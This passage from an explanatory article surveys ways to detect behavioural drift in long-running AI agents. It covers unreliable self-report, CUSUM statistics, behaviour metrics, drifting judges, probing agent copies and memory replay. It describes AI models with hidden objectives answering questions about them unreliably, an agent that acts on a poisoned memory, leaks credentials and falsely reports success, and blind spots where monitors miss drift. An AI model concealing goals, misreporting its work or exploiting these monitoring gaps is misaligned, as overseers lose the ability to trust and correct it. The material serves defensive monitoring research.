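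A hidden state can influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its answers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers induced a "pain" state in models. The state changed what the models did, and the researchers could decode it from the activations at the point where the answer formed. But when asked about the state, the models reported it almost no more often than in matched controls, and the only excess was 2.2 percentage points. The models could learn to name the state without error, so the information was available to them.

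Asking an agent about hidden goals can also be unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and a version trained to have a hidden objective with 22 yes/no questions about objectives and trained behaviours, and both answered unreliably. A confession is therefore a reason to investigate an agent but not proof of drift, and a denial is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Self-report might become more reliable with training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on decisions that reflected a preference, and some models began to describe that preference accurately without being trained to. The researchers could tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones by checking whether similar parts of the network contributed to the decision and to the description. A monitor without access to the network can't make that comparison, and it can't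 tell from the answers alone which kind of model gave them.

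## Statistical tests on the stream of outputs

An agent's own account of its goals is weak evidence, but a monitor can also count its actions. Although one odd action may be chance, a lasting change in how often odd actions occur should become visible in a long enough record. Statisticians have worked out how long that record has to be.

The problem is called quickest change detection. Each task produces an output $X_n$, such as "fault" or "no fault". At first the outputs follow a baseline distribution $f_0$, and after some unknown task they follow a changed distribution $f_1$. After every task the monitor decides whether to raise an alarm. The goal is to have few false alarms and a short detection delay, which is the number of tasks between the change and the alarm.

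### Adding up evidence

The earliest method, Shewhart's control chart, raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that it can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores all earlier data. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm when } W_n \ge h.$$

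The logarithm is positive if the latest output is more likely under the changed distribution and negative if it is more likely under the baseline. The total therefore tends to fall before a change and rise after it. Because the total never goes below zero, a long run of good work can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

The threshold $h$ sets the trade-off. If nothing changes, the average number of tasks before a false alarm is at least $e^h$. If the outputs do change, the delay is approximately

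$$\frac{h}{D(f_1\|f_0)}, \qquad D(f_1\|f_0) = \sum_x f_1(x)\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence each output provides after the change. Lorden and Lai proved that when false alarms are rare, no other test can do substantially better in the worst case. A long delay is therefore mostly due to the data, and a better test on the same data won't remove it.

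Suppose an agent's fault rate rises from 1% to 3%, and the operator wants false alarms to be at least 10,000 tasks apart on average. The threshold is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.21. Each fault adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the total, and each faultless task subtracts 0.02. The divergence is

$$D = 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} = 0.0132,$$

so the delay is $9.21/0.0132$, or about 700 tasks. In that time the agent commits about 21 faults instead of the usual 7. Other changes from the same baseline give very different delays, even when the operator designs the test for exactly the right change.

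| Fault rate after the change | Divergence per task | Approximate delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 8,400 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 700 |
| 5% | 0.0413 | 220 |
| 10% | 0.1445 | 64 |

The guaranteed average gap of $e^h$ tasks between false alarms is conservative. In the 3% example, an approximate calculation puts the real average gap at more than a million tasks. A threshold of about 4.2 would reduce the gap to 10,000 tasks and the detection delay to under 300. Halme and Koivunen note that operators can find such a threshold by simulation, but this requires a good model of the baseline.

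### When the assumptions fail

The operator has to choose $f_1$ before knowing what the drift will be. If the test is designed for a rise to 3%, its total tends to climb only when the true rate exceeds about 1.8%. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm comes only from a chance cluster of faults, after roughly 18,000 tasks on average. *Many Steps into One* (2026) shows that in this situation the delay grows as a power of the time between false alarms, whereas it normally grows only as the logarithm. Making false alarms rarer therefore adds much more delay than it normally would.

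The operator also has to estimate the baseline fault rate, $f_0$. If the true rate is 1%, a trial of 500 tasks will contain five faults on average, but there is a 12% chance of two or fewer. An operator who saw two would estimate $f_0$ at 0.4%. A test designed to detect a tripling of that rate would then raise an alarm after about 3,000 tasks, even though the agent had not changed. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports this kind of problem in a different field, where short calibration caused more false alarms than the theory predicted.

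These formulas also treat tasks as independent. An agent's faults may cluster, for example because one difficult project produces a week of similar tasks. A cluster can push the total over the threshold without any drift, so the guarantee of $e^h$ no longer holds.

CUSUM can still work on real model output. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used a trained network to supply the evidence from each token, and its detector raised an alarm about 12 tokens after a model began to hallucinate. Accumulating evidence over several tokens shortened the delay by about 3.4 tokens. But the experiment used texts in which the start of the hallucination was known, and nobody has comparable examples of a kind of drift that hasn't happened yet.

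If the divergence is zero, no test on that output can detect the drift. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) notes that the divergence is zero only when $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the same distribution. Every output is then equally likely with and without drift, so each logarithm is zero and any test raises alarms equally often in both cases. *Trivium* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the controllers of agents' memory, therefore limits its guarantee to changes that separate the monitored statistic by some minimum amount.

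The result applies only to the output the monitor records. If the credit agent described earlier starts approving different applicants while its approval rate stays steady, the divergence in that rate is zero, but a record of each decision with the applicant's details may reveal the change.

### Waiting for a rare trigger

Suppose a trigger condition arises once in 1,000 tasks and the drifted agent then fails 38% of the time, the rate Chen found when compaction had removed a rule. The chance of a failure on any one task is

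$$q = 0.001 \times 0.38 = 0.00038.$$

If tasks are independent, the first failure comes after $1/q$ tasks on average, or about 2,600. The chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ tasks is $1-(1-q)^n$, which reaches 95% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.00038)} \approx 7{,}900.$$

An agent that handles 20 tasks a day would need more than a year to do that many. Until then, a clean record could still come from an agent that lost the rule on the first day. If the current workload never contains the trigger, the monitor has to supply an input that does.

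These figures also assume that the monitor recognises the failure and counts it separately. If the original agent never made this mistake, one instance is enough for an alarm. But suppose the monitor records only whether a task went wrong, and 1% of tasks go wrong for unrelated reasons. The drift then raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.038%, and at the threshold of 9.21 the delay exceeds a million tasks. Lowering the threshold until false alarms actually came every 10,000 tasks would hardly help, because alarms would be only slightly more frequent with the drift than without it. Listing in advance the actions an agent must never take therefore helps an operator far more than collecting additional general scores.

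### Measures of agent behaviour

Researchers have proposed several richer summaries of what agents do. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, measures entropy over an agent's actions instead of over possible next tokens. If a share $p_i$ of its actions are of type $i$, the action entropy is

$$H_A = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Tool entropy applies the same formula to tools, and trajectory entropy applies it to whole sequences of steps. An agent that always searches, reads and then answers has a trajectory entropy of zero. Arigbabu suggests an operator might investigate if tool entropy suddenly rises on tasks that used to need a single tool.

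Entropy stays the same when two actions swap frequencies. An agent that reads files in 80% of its steps and edits them in 20% has an action entropy of 0.72 bits, and so does one that reads in 20% and edits in 80%. The divergence between those two distributions is large, so a CUSUM on the actions themselves would detect the switch quickly. Arigbabu calculated the measures on 72 synthetic traces and six runs of real agents that drew up study plans, but did not test whether entropy can detect drift. The two real agents, built with different software, had identical entropies because Arigbabu had mapped both onto the same planning steps.

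*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index between 0 and 1. The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the choice and order of tools, agreement between cooperating agents, and how often people have to step in. The first 20 interactions form the baseline. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions, and the monitor reports drift if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

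A weighted average like this can hide a serious change. The settings that an agent gives its tools count for a third of a category with a weight of 0.25. If they changed completely while everything else stayed the same, the index would fall only from 1 to about 0.92, still well above the alarm level. The baseline is also very short, at 20 interactions. An agent with a 1% fault rate has an 82% chance of showing no faults in that many.

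Rath's evidence comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows. The paper's figures, such as a median of 73 interactions before detectable drift and a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, describe how Rath's simulation behaves and are not estimates for deployed agents.

Hafez and colleagues worked with real conversations. Besides checking whether messages arrive intact, they measured how much a message influences the reply. If $S$ is what one side has just received, $A$ is the message it sends and $S'$ is what it receives next, the measure is

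$$\varepsilon_A = \frac{I(A;S'\mid S)}{H(S'\mid S)}.$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the next message given $S$, and the numerator is how much knowing $A$ reduces it. When the researchers replaced each message with one from another turn, the measure fell by 87–92%, so it does respond to whether a message and its reply belong together. However, only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model gave a usable reading on the model's side, and one person wrote the human half of all 58. Hafez and colleagues say they did not evaluate change points, false-alarm rates or detection delays.

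In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned the records of agents in 12 public datasets into maps of which action can follow which, each with between 7 and 43 states. Features based on these maps predicted which runs would fail, with an AUC of up to 0.94. Predictions made during a run were much weaker, with an AUC of 0.66 for one coding agent when the run was a quarter complete.

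In the same study, a single map built from four different language models fitted every step each model took on a customer-service benchmark. Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness and the tasks shape the order of actions more than the model does. A monitor that checks only whether an agent's steps follow a familiar order could therefore miss a complete change of model. Models may still differ in how often they take each step, so a test on frequencies is more likely to detect the change.

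### Comparing whole distributions

An average can stay the same while the distribution around it changes. For example, an agent may write more excellent reports and more terrible ones. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare whole distributions of scores. Both the baseline model and the current one answer each prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers from 0 to 1, giving $b_t$ and $b'_t$. The test then places an imaginary bet that the two distributions differ:

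$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(b_t)-\phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

Here $M_t$ is the bettor's money after $t$ prompts, and $\phi_{t-1}$ is a small neural network trained on earlier answers to find which scores distinguish the models. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the operator is willing to ignore. If the true difference is no larger than $\varepsilon$, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough.

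Richter and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose safety training they had partly undone. With up to 2,000 samples, it detected almost 80% of even the smallest changes in the toxicity of answers, with a false alarm rate below 5%. It needed only about 100 samples to detect a large difference in translation quality. The researchers warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds to one phrase. The test also needs answers from the baseline model, so an operator monitoring an agent would have to keep a working copy of the approved version, including its memory.

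| Measure | Evidence | Did the researchers test detection of drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Action, tool and trajectory entropy (Arigbabu) | 72 synthetic traces, six real agent runs | No |
| Agent Stability Index (Rath) | 847 simulated workflows | Only in simulation |
| Influence of a message on the reply (Hafez and colleagues) | Real conversations, no known faults | No |
| Maps of action order (Cho and colleagues) | Mostly real agent records | No, they predicted failures of single runs |
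| Test on distributions of scores (Richter and colleagues) | Real language models, not agents | Yes, for changes the researchers made by fine-tuning |

None of these studies followed a real long-running agent through a known change in its memory or goals. The distribution test has the best support, but that support comes from detecting changes in a model, which is an easier problem.

### Changed workloads

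An alarm means the outputs have changed, but the cause may lie outside the agent. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 11% of its work to 56%, its overall failure rate rises from 1% to 3% even though its internal state is the same. A shift toward easier tasks can lower the failure rate and hide real drift.

Testing each kind of task separately can detect drift sooner when it affects only a few kinds. If there are ten equally common kinds and drift triples the fault rate in one of them, the overall fault rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. A single test on all tasks would take nearly 50,000 tasks to detect that rise. A separate test needs about 700 tasks of the affected kind, or about 7,000 in total. If drift affects all ten kinds equally, the single test is faster because it can combine the evidence. An operator can run both, but this produces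 more false alarms.

Separate tests for each task category don't help with a new kind of task, which has no baseline. They also miss changes in difficulty within a category, such as when customers start sending longer contracts.

### Updates by the provider

Many operators rent their model from a provider. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers offer fixed versions but may still change the model itself or the software and hardware that run it. An operator looking for corrupted memory needs to rule out such a change, because it could also affect the agent's outputs.

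In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a cheap way to check the model on its own. They look for short prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score. At the lowest temperature, where the model picks a top-scoring token, it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives only one. Without a tie, such a small change usually leaves the top token the same and so doesn't show in the output. In tests on open models, the method separated changed from unchanged models with an AUC of 0.87 even after a single step of fine-tuning.

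The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. The method detects changes but doesn't show whether they matter for the agent's work.

Changes to the harness can be harder to isolate. In March and April 2026, three changes by Anthropic made its coding agent Claude Code worse for some users. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like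 a broad, inconsistent decline that was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Anthropic's evaluations initially missed the problems. A broader set later showed that the instruction to write less caused a 3% drop. Small drops like this take a lot of data to establish. If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, detecting the change takes about 4,400 tasks at a threshold of 9.21. Recovery from errors can also hide a fault. Anthropic said its evaluations missed an earlier episode, in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*).

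A user's logs contained a clear signal. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, which found that the agent had moved from researching first to editing first. According to VibeCodeHQ, the agent read 6.6 files for each file it edited in early February, and 2.0 by mid-March. If reads and edits were independent events, the divergence between the two periods would be 0.13 per action, and a CUSUM could detect the change within about 70 actions.

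The cause was much less clear. The ratio had fallen before the bug of 26 March, so the bug can't explain the drop. The lower reasoning effort and a change in the user's projects may each explain part of it. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

### A judge that drifts

According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo used Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the logs, even though it was the model being investigated. Counting reads and edits requires little judgement, but many monitors use a language model to judge whether an output is acceptable, and that model can change too. Operators who access it through a commercial service are exposed to the same unannounced updates that Chauvin and colleagues found.

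Let $p$ be the agent's true fault rate, $s$ the share of faults that the judge catches, and $r$ the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The monitor records a fault rate of

$$sp + r(1-p).$$

If the agent's fault rate $p$ is 1% and the judge catches every fault ($s = 1$) and raises no false alarms ($r = 0$), the judge records a fault rate of 1%. If an update makes the judge stricter and $r$ rises to 2%, the recorded rate becomes 3% although the agent hasn't changed. If instead the agent's fault rate triples while the judge's catch rate falls to a third, the recorded rate stays at 1%. The divergence between the judge's verdicts before and after the change is then zero, so no test on those verdicts can detect the drift.

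To check whether the judge itself has changed, an operator can keep a fixed set of outputs with verdicts that people have confirmed, and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Any lasting change in the scores must come from the judge, because the outputs are the same. The set needs to include the kinds of fault that matter, because a judge can get worse at recognising one kind while its other verdicts stay the same.

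### Baselines that follow the drift

An operator who updates the baseline to reflect new work or approved learning can also absorb slow drift into it, and a rough calculation shows how much.

Suppose the fault rate starts at 1% and rises steadily by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 tasks. If the operator resets the baseline every 1,000 tasks, the test compares only neighbouring periods, such as 1.0% with 1.1%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 190,000 tasks, but the next reset comes after 1,000. The fault rate reaches 3% after 20,000 tasks, probably without an alarm. If the operator keeps the original baseline, the test designed to detect a rise to 3% would typically raise an alarm within about 12,000 tasks, when the rate is around 2.2%.

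Keeping the original baseline alongside the recent one is safer, because the recent baseline helps detect sudden faults and the original helps detect slow drift. When the operator approves an update to the agent, they can set a new fixed baseline, but they should first compare it with the old one and decide whether the update explains the whole difference. Otherwise, any drift that built up before the update becomes part of the new baseline.

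## Probing the agent and replaying it with altered state

When a forbidden request is rare, a monitor that only waits for one may need thousands of tasks to catch an agent that has lost the rule. If the monitor makes the request itself, seven attempts are usually enough, because at the 38% violation rate that Chen found, the chance of seven clean results in a row is $0.62^7$, or about 3.5%.

### Choosing the input

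Probes work because an agent's input determines which part of its state it reads, unlike in a linear system. A question about a large refund can make the agent read a rule that it hadn't read in months of other work. The probe's wording also matters, as Liu and colleagues showed with an optimised prompt.

Asking the agent about a rule is usually a poor probe. The question contains the words that retrieval searches for, so it may bring up a rule that the agent would miss in ordinary work. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) uses ordinary tasks instead. The agent's history contains a rule or pattern, the final request (for a new password-reset function, for example) doesn't mention that rule or pattern, and the researchers grade the result. In some probes, nobody states the pattern, and the user only demonstrates it over four to six sessions.

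A probe can also be a sequence of inputs. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) points out that two memory systems can be equally accurate even if one overwrites old memories as soon as new evidence arrives and the other keeps outdated memories until someone explicitly corrects them. Its method is to control what the agent learns and in what order, and then observe the answers without access to the memory. A monitor could use such sequences to look for changes in an agent's memory policy.

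### Why the monitor should probe a copy

Probing the live agent changes it, because the probe enters the context and the agent may save it to memory. If the probe mentions a rule the agent has lost, it may restore that rule for the rest of the session. The agent then passes, and the result doesn't show how it behaved before the probe. If the probe invites a forbidden action, the agent may carry it out and affect real recipients.

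*ProbeID* (2026) illustrates the problem using a simple tool that adds 1 to a counter at every call and returns the total. The researchers wanted to distinguish it from an impostor that adds 2. When they probed one running instance repeatedly, the genuine tool's later answers didn't match its earlier ones, and their check gave no verdict in any of 30 trials. When they started a fresh instance for each set of probes, the genuine tool's answers matched from one set to the next.

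An operator can avoid this by probing copies:

1. Pause the agent between two steps and save its full state.
2. Start a copy from the saved state, with payments, outgoing messages and other real effects blocked or sent to a stand-in.
3. Give the copy one test task and record its replies and tool calls.
4. Discard the copy and start a new one for the next task, so that no task influences another.
5. Run each task several times, and do the same with copies of the approved baseline.
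6. Compare the two sets of results while the live agent continues from where it stopped.

The test tasks should cover every trigger condition someone can name, such as a request that a written rule forbids, a purchase just above the spending limit, or a choice between two goals that don't usually conflict.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure on real coding sessions. They copied the conversation at various points, asked a short unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy. In a fresh chat, a model may answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may name Python. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model meaningless filler as long as the conversation, so length alone can't explain a difference.

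Judges scored the models' answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant style. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. In tests on all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, and compaction didn't reliably remove it. The size of the shift is uncertain. It averaged 0.165 points across the sessions when scored by the main judge, a language model, but scores from five judges differed even on its direction.

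The baseline also determines what a difference means. Text from an unrelated coding session changed the answers about as much as the agent's own history did. The probes therefore detected that a model had been reading real agent work, but not that anything in this history had gone wrong. An operator who suspects a corrupted memory should compare the agent with a copy that holds the approved memory, so that only the memory differs.

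Saved copies can also help date a change. *ManimAgent* (2026) ran the same fixed tasks on frozen memories with 0, 50, 100 and 200 entries, so that the order of the agent's live tasks couldn't affect the comparison. Similarly, if a probe fails today, an operator can run it on older copies. With 32 weekly copies, halving the range each time takes five comparisons, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

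### What a full copy contains

Copying only the conversation leaves out most of the places where an agent's state is held. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which splits a coding agent's run into two continuations, saves the workspace, tools, recorded history, settings and counters, and the state of the program that controls the agent.

Running programs are harder to save. An agent may have a database or design tool open that holds many gigabytes in memory. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimeTravelContainer* that the usual way of copying a Docker container, an isolated environment for running programs, discards whatever those programs held in memory. Their system copies the running programs, their memory, the files and the internal network connections, and lets the copies share any memory that neither has changed. For one chip-design tool, this cut the time per copy from 86.5 seconds to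 1.03 seconds, which is fast enough for an operator to make a fresh copy for every test task.

Another approach is to rebuild the saved point from a log. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that does this using recorded model and tool responses, so it doesn't have to call the model or the tools again. According to the paper, most agent frameworks can't branch a run because nobody can reconstruct their state.

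An incomplete copy can produce a false alarm or hide a real change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists incomplete restoration among the main ways a harness mishandles state. *Transfiver* (2026) suggests testing a copy by saving the state, restoring it in a fresh process and giving the restored system the same next input as the original. If the randomness also matches, both should produce the same output and next state. If they don't, the copy is missing something that affects the agent, such as an unlogged cache. Passing the test once is weaker evidence that the copy is complete, since the response to that input may not depend on the missing part.

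An operator can't copy some parts of an agent's environment, such as a bank account, a colleague's inbox or a rented model. For tools with lasting effects, *ProbeID* recommends a test version that the operator can reset, or a mode that only simulates the action. If neither exists, it recommends giving no verdict. A crude substitute can mislead. If a simulated email service always reports success, the test can't show what the agent does when a message bounces.

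### Replaying with one part changed

A probe changes the agent's input but not its saved state. In a replay, the operator restores a saved point, alters one part of the state, such as a single memory entry, and compares what the original and altered versions do next when given the same input. If everything else is equal, the altered part caused any difference. Chen ran this kind of test by putting a lost rule back into a summary. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audits agents similarly, by varying parts of the harness, and reports that small changes to memory that a user wouldn't see measurably affected behaviour.

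Replay requires someone to read and edit the agent's internal state, so it can't be done from outputs alone. Probing a copy requires less access, because the tester can judge the copy by its outputs, but someone with access to the state still has to make the copy. A customer who can only send messages to an agent service can't use either method. They can probe the live agent and accept the side effects, or open a new session that may lack the state in question.

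In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use replay to find the memory responsible for "memory drift", their term for a malicious or misleading entry changing what an agent does. In their example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories, including one that looks suspicious but is harmless and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses the address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Only a replay without the harmful instruction identifies the routine-looking entry as the cause.

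The procedure starts just before an action, after the agent has retrieved $K$ memories. The agent continues once with all of them intact and once for each memory $m_k$, with that memory replaced by a neutralised version. A language model writes this version by removing the suspected instruction and keeping the harmless facts. All the runs share the same history, tool state, environment and random seed, and continue until the task ends. Pan and colleagues discard the comparison for a memory if the rewrite failed to remove the instruction or damaged the rest of the entry.

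They then score the memory on four yes-or-no questions, which together form its drift score.

| Component | With the original memory | With the memory neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | The agent takes one action next | It uses a different tool, different arguments or a different order of steps |
| Attack removal | The attack succeeds | The attack fails |
| Violation removal | The agent breaks a policy | It doesn't break the policy |
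| Task recovery | The legitimate task fails | The task succeeds |

The last three components count only improvements. If neutralising a memory causes an attack to succeed, that isn't evidence that the original memory did harm.

Scoring every memory this way is too slow for a working agent. With four memories and three repetitions, a single action requires 15 continuations, three original and twelve altered. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and train a smaller language model, with about 7 billion parameters, to predict the four components. Its inputs are the task, the history and the retrieved memories, but not the agent's next action or anything after it. If any of the four predictions for a memory reaches a threshold, the system neutralises that memory before the agent acts.

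Across three benchmarks and three agents, the predictor's AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few examples, scored 0.68 to 0.85. Harmful memories are rare, so even a good predictor raises many false alarms. On the hardest benchmark, about 4% of one agent's memories were harmful. A threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless memories caught 55% of the harmful ones, so roughly four in five flagged memories would be harmless. Rewriting a harmless memory does less damage than deleting it, but task success collapsed when the researchers lowered the threshold until the system rewrote nearly everything.

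Pan and colleagues also tested the method as a defence against three kinds of attack on three other benchmarks. The attacks succeeded in 20–77% of cases without protection and in 3–6% with it. Task success rose in all nine combinations of attack and benchmark. The system added 1.52 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting. Running the replays during the task instead took roughly 20 times as long.

Attackers planted all these memories, though, and each contained a specific instruction that could be removed. The experiments don't test entries that repeated summarising has gradually distorted. Neutralising an existing entry also can't reveal a rule that has disappeared, because the replay would have to add the rule back, and someone would have to know what it was.

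Changing one memory at a time also misses duplicates. If two entries contain the same false payment address, neutralising either leaves the other in place, so the attack still succeeds and both appear harmless. But the method can catch the two entries that together give a contractor access to customer data, because removing either one prevents the harm.

### Differences due to chance

Two runs can differ even if nothing in the agent's state has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results still varied at temperature 0, the lowest setting. A rise of three percentage points on a single run of the benchmark could be due to chance. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) ran 948 questions twice under identical conditions and also found that shared model services don't give reproducible results at temperature 0.

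Suppose an agent chooses one tool in 90% of runs and another in 10%, whatever its memory contains. Two independent runs make different choices with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. An operator who replays the task once with a memory removed therefore has an 18% chance of wrongly concluding that the memory affected the choice. If the operator instead runs three pairs, each with and without the memory, and goes by the majority, the risk falls to about 9%. With five pairs, it falls to about 4%.

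Using the same random seed in both branches reduces chance differences between them, but it can't control randomness in the tools or in a provider's hardware. Pan and colleagues found that using three replays instead of one raised their predictor's AUC from 0.924 to 0.941 in one test, while further repetitions added nothing. As a control, the operator can replay the same saved point several times without altering it to see how much the runs differ by chance, then check whether altering the state produces a larger difference.

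### How much state the log misses, and how much of it matters

Two standard quantities from information theory separate state that a log fails to record from state that affects what the agent does. Let $T$ be the log, $S$ the hidden state and $A$ the next action. Then

$$H(S\mid T) = -\sum_{t,s} p(t,s)\log_2 p(s\mid t), \qquad I(S;A\mid T) = H(A\mid T)-H(A\mid S,T).$$

$H(S\mid T)$ is the average number of bits about the state that a reader of the log still lacks. $I(S;A\mid T)$, which can't be larger than $H(S\mid T)$, is how much knowing the state would reduce the reader's uncertainty about the next action. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) uses $I(S;A\mid T)$ for a related problem, training a model on actions that depended on information the model can't see. There it measures how much worse even the best possible predictor does without that information.

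For example, an agent might have ten stored yes-or-no settings that its log doesn't record. To the monitor, each is equally likely to be on or off, independently of the others, so $H(S\mid T)$ is 10 bits. The agent doesn't read the settings while it adds up invoices, so its next action has the same probabilities whatever the settings are, and $I(S;A\mid T)=0$.

Now suppose someone asks the agent to publish code, and one setting determines whether the code is public or private. The log still misses 10 bits, but $I(S;A\mid T)$ rises to 1 bit. If the agent followed the setting in only 90% of cases, $I(S;A\mid T)$ would be 0.53 bits. An average over all tasks can hide this dependence on the setting. If one task in 100 involves publishing code and the agent always follows the setting, the average is only 0.01 bits per task, even though a wrong setting could expose a company's source code. An operator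 should therefore estimate $I(S;A\mid T)$ separately for each kind of task.

The log and the actions alone don't determine either quantity. Suppose two agents each publish half of their projects. One decides at random, so $I(S;A\mid T)=0$. The other follows a hidden setting that differs between projects, so $I(S;A\mid T)=1$ bit. Their logs and actions have the same distribution, but a replay can distinguish them. If we restore one project, switch the setting on and run the same step 20 times, the first agent's choices will almost certainly vary, while the second will make the same choice every time.

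Replay also helps separate cause from correlation. A user might send an unlogged message that asks for public code and also changes the setting. The setting would then predict the agent's choice even if the agent never read it, but changing only the setting in a replay would have no effect on the choice. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity in systems with private reasoning and proposes a counterfactual test. In these systems, a transcript may look much the same whether one part of the system reached a conclusion independently, read another part's private notes, or was influenced through public messages.

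### Training an agent to reveal its state

A developer can train an agent so that its ordinary actions reveal more, instead of looking for better probes. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) tried this in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* with a simulated aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. An observer sees only the commanded bank angle and tries to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity from it.

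An aircraft can stay near a point by circling it. On a perfect circle its bank angle is constant, so an observer who sees only that angle can work out which circle the aircraft is on but not where on the circle it is. The agent performs its task well, but many different states produce the same action, so the observer can't tell them apart.

The researchers built the observer into the training. It uses a form of Kalman estimator that knows the aircraft's dynamics and control policy, and the agent earns a reward both for staying close and for being easy to track:

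$$r = \left[\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{R_0^2}\right) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^\top \Sigma_e e}{R_1^2}\right)\right]\Delta t.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the point, $e$ is the observer's error and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The matrix $\Sigma_e$ weights the parts of the error, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ determine how quickly the two rewards fall.

Across 14,500 simulated flights, the observer's average position error after 200 seconds was 274 metres for an agent trained only on the task and 12 metres for one trained with the extra reward. Much of this difference came from flights on which the observer lost track completely, which made up almost a third of the first agent's total. Excluding those flights, the observer's average error for the first agent was still 22 metres. The second agent's task reward at the 80th percentile was only slightly lower (79.1 compared with 80.1), but its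 training took nearly five times as many simulation steps.

The flight path changed very little. In one example, the second agent still flew in a rough circle, but the centre was slightly to one side of the point. No single command revealed the full state, but about 50 seconds of commands, or two circuits, did. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird conclude that many policies perform the task almost equally well, so training can favour one that is also observable.

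The aircraft's state consists of four numbers, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for an agent with a large memory. A developer could try something similar by rewarding a language-model agent when a reader can tell from its tool calls which notes it used. But the observer relies on knowing the agent's policy. If the agent's weights later change, the observer will still interpret its actions using the old policy. The method is therefore better suited to tracking memory than to detecting changes in the policy.

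### Triggers nobody listed

Fixed test tasks cover only the trigger conditions that someone thought of, and a small difference between the test and the trigger can hide a change. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) studied attacks that plant a harmful instruction in an agent's memory. Three of the models tested stored the instruction but leaked data only when asked to send a message, not when asked to draft one, so a test that covered only drafting would have passed all three.

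An operator who can read the memory can write at least one test task for each entry. For Alzahrani's research agent, seven runs per memory file would come to more than 11,000 runs, and each test might still use the wrong wording. This approach also can't find a trigger that exists only in the weights.

### Tests the agent can recognise

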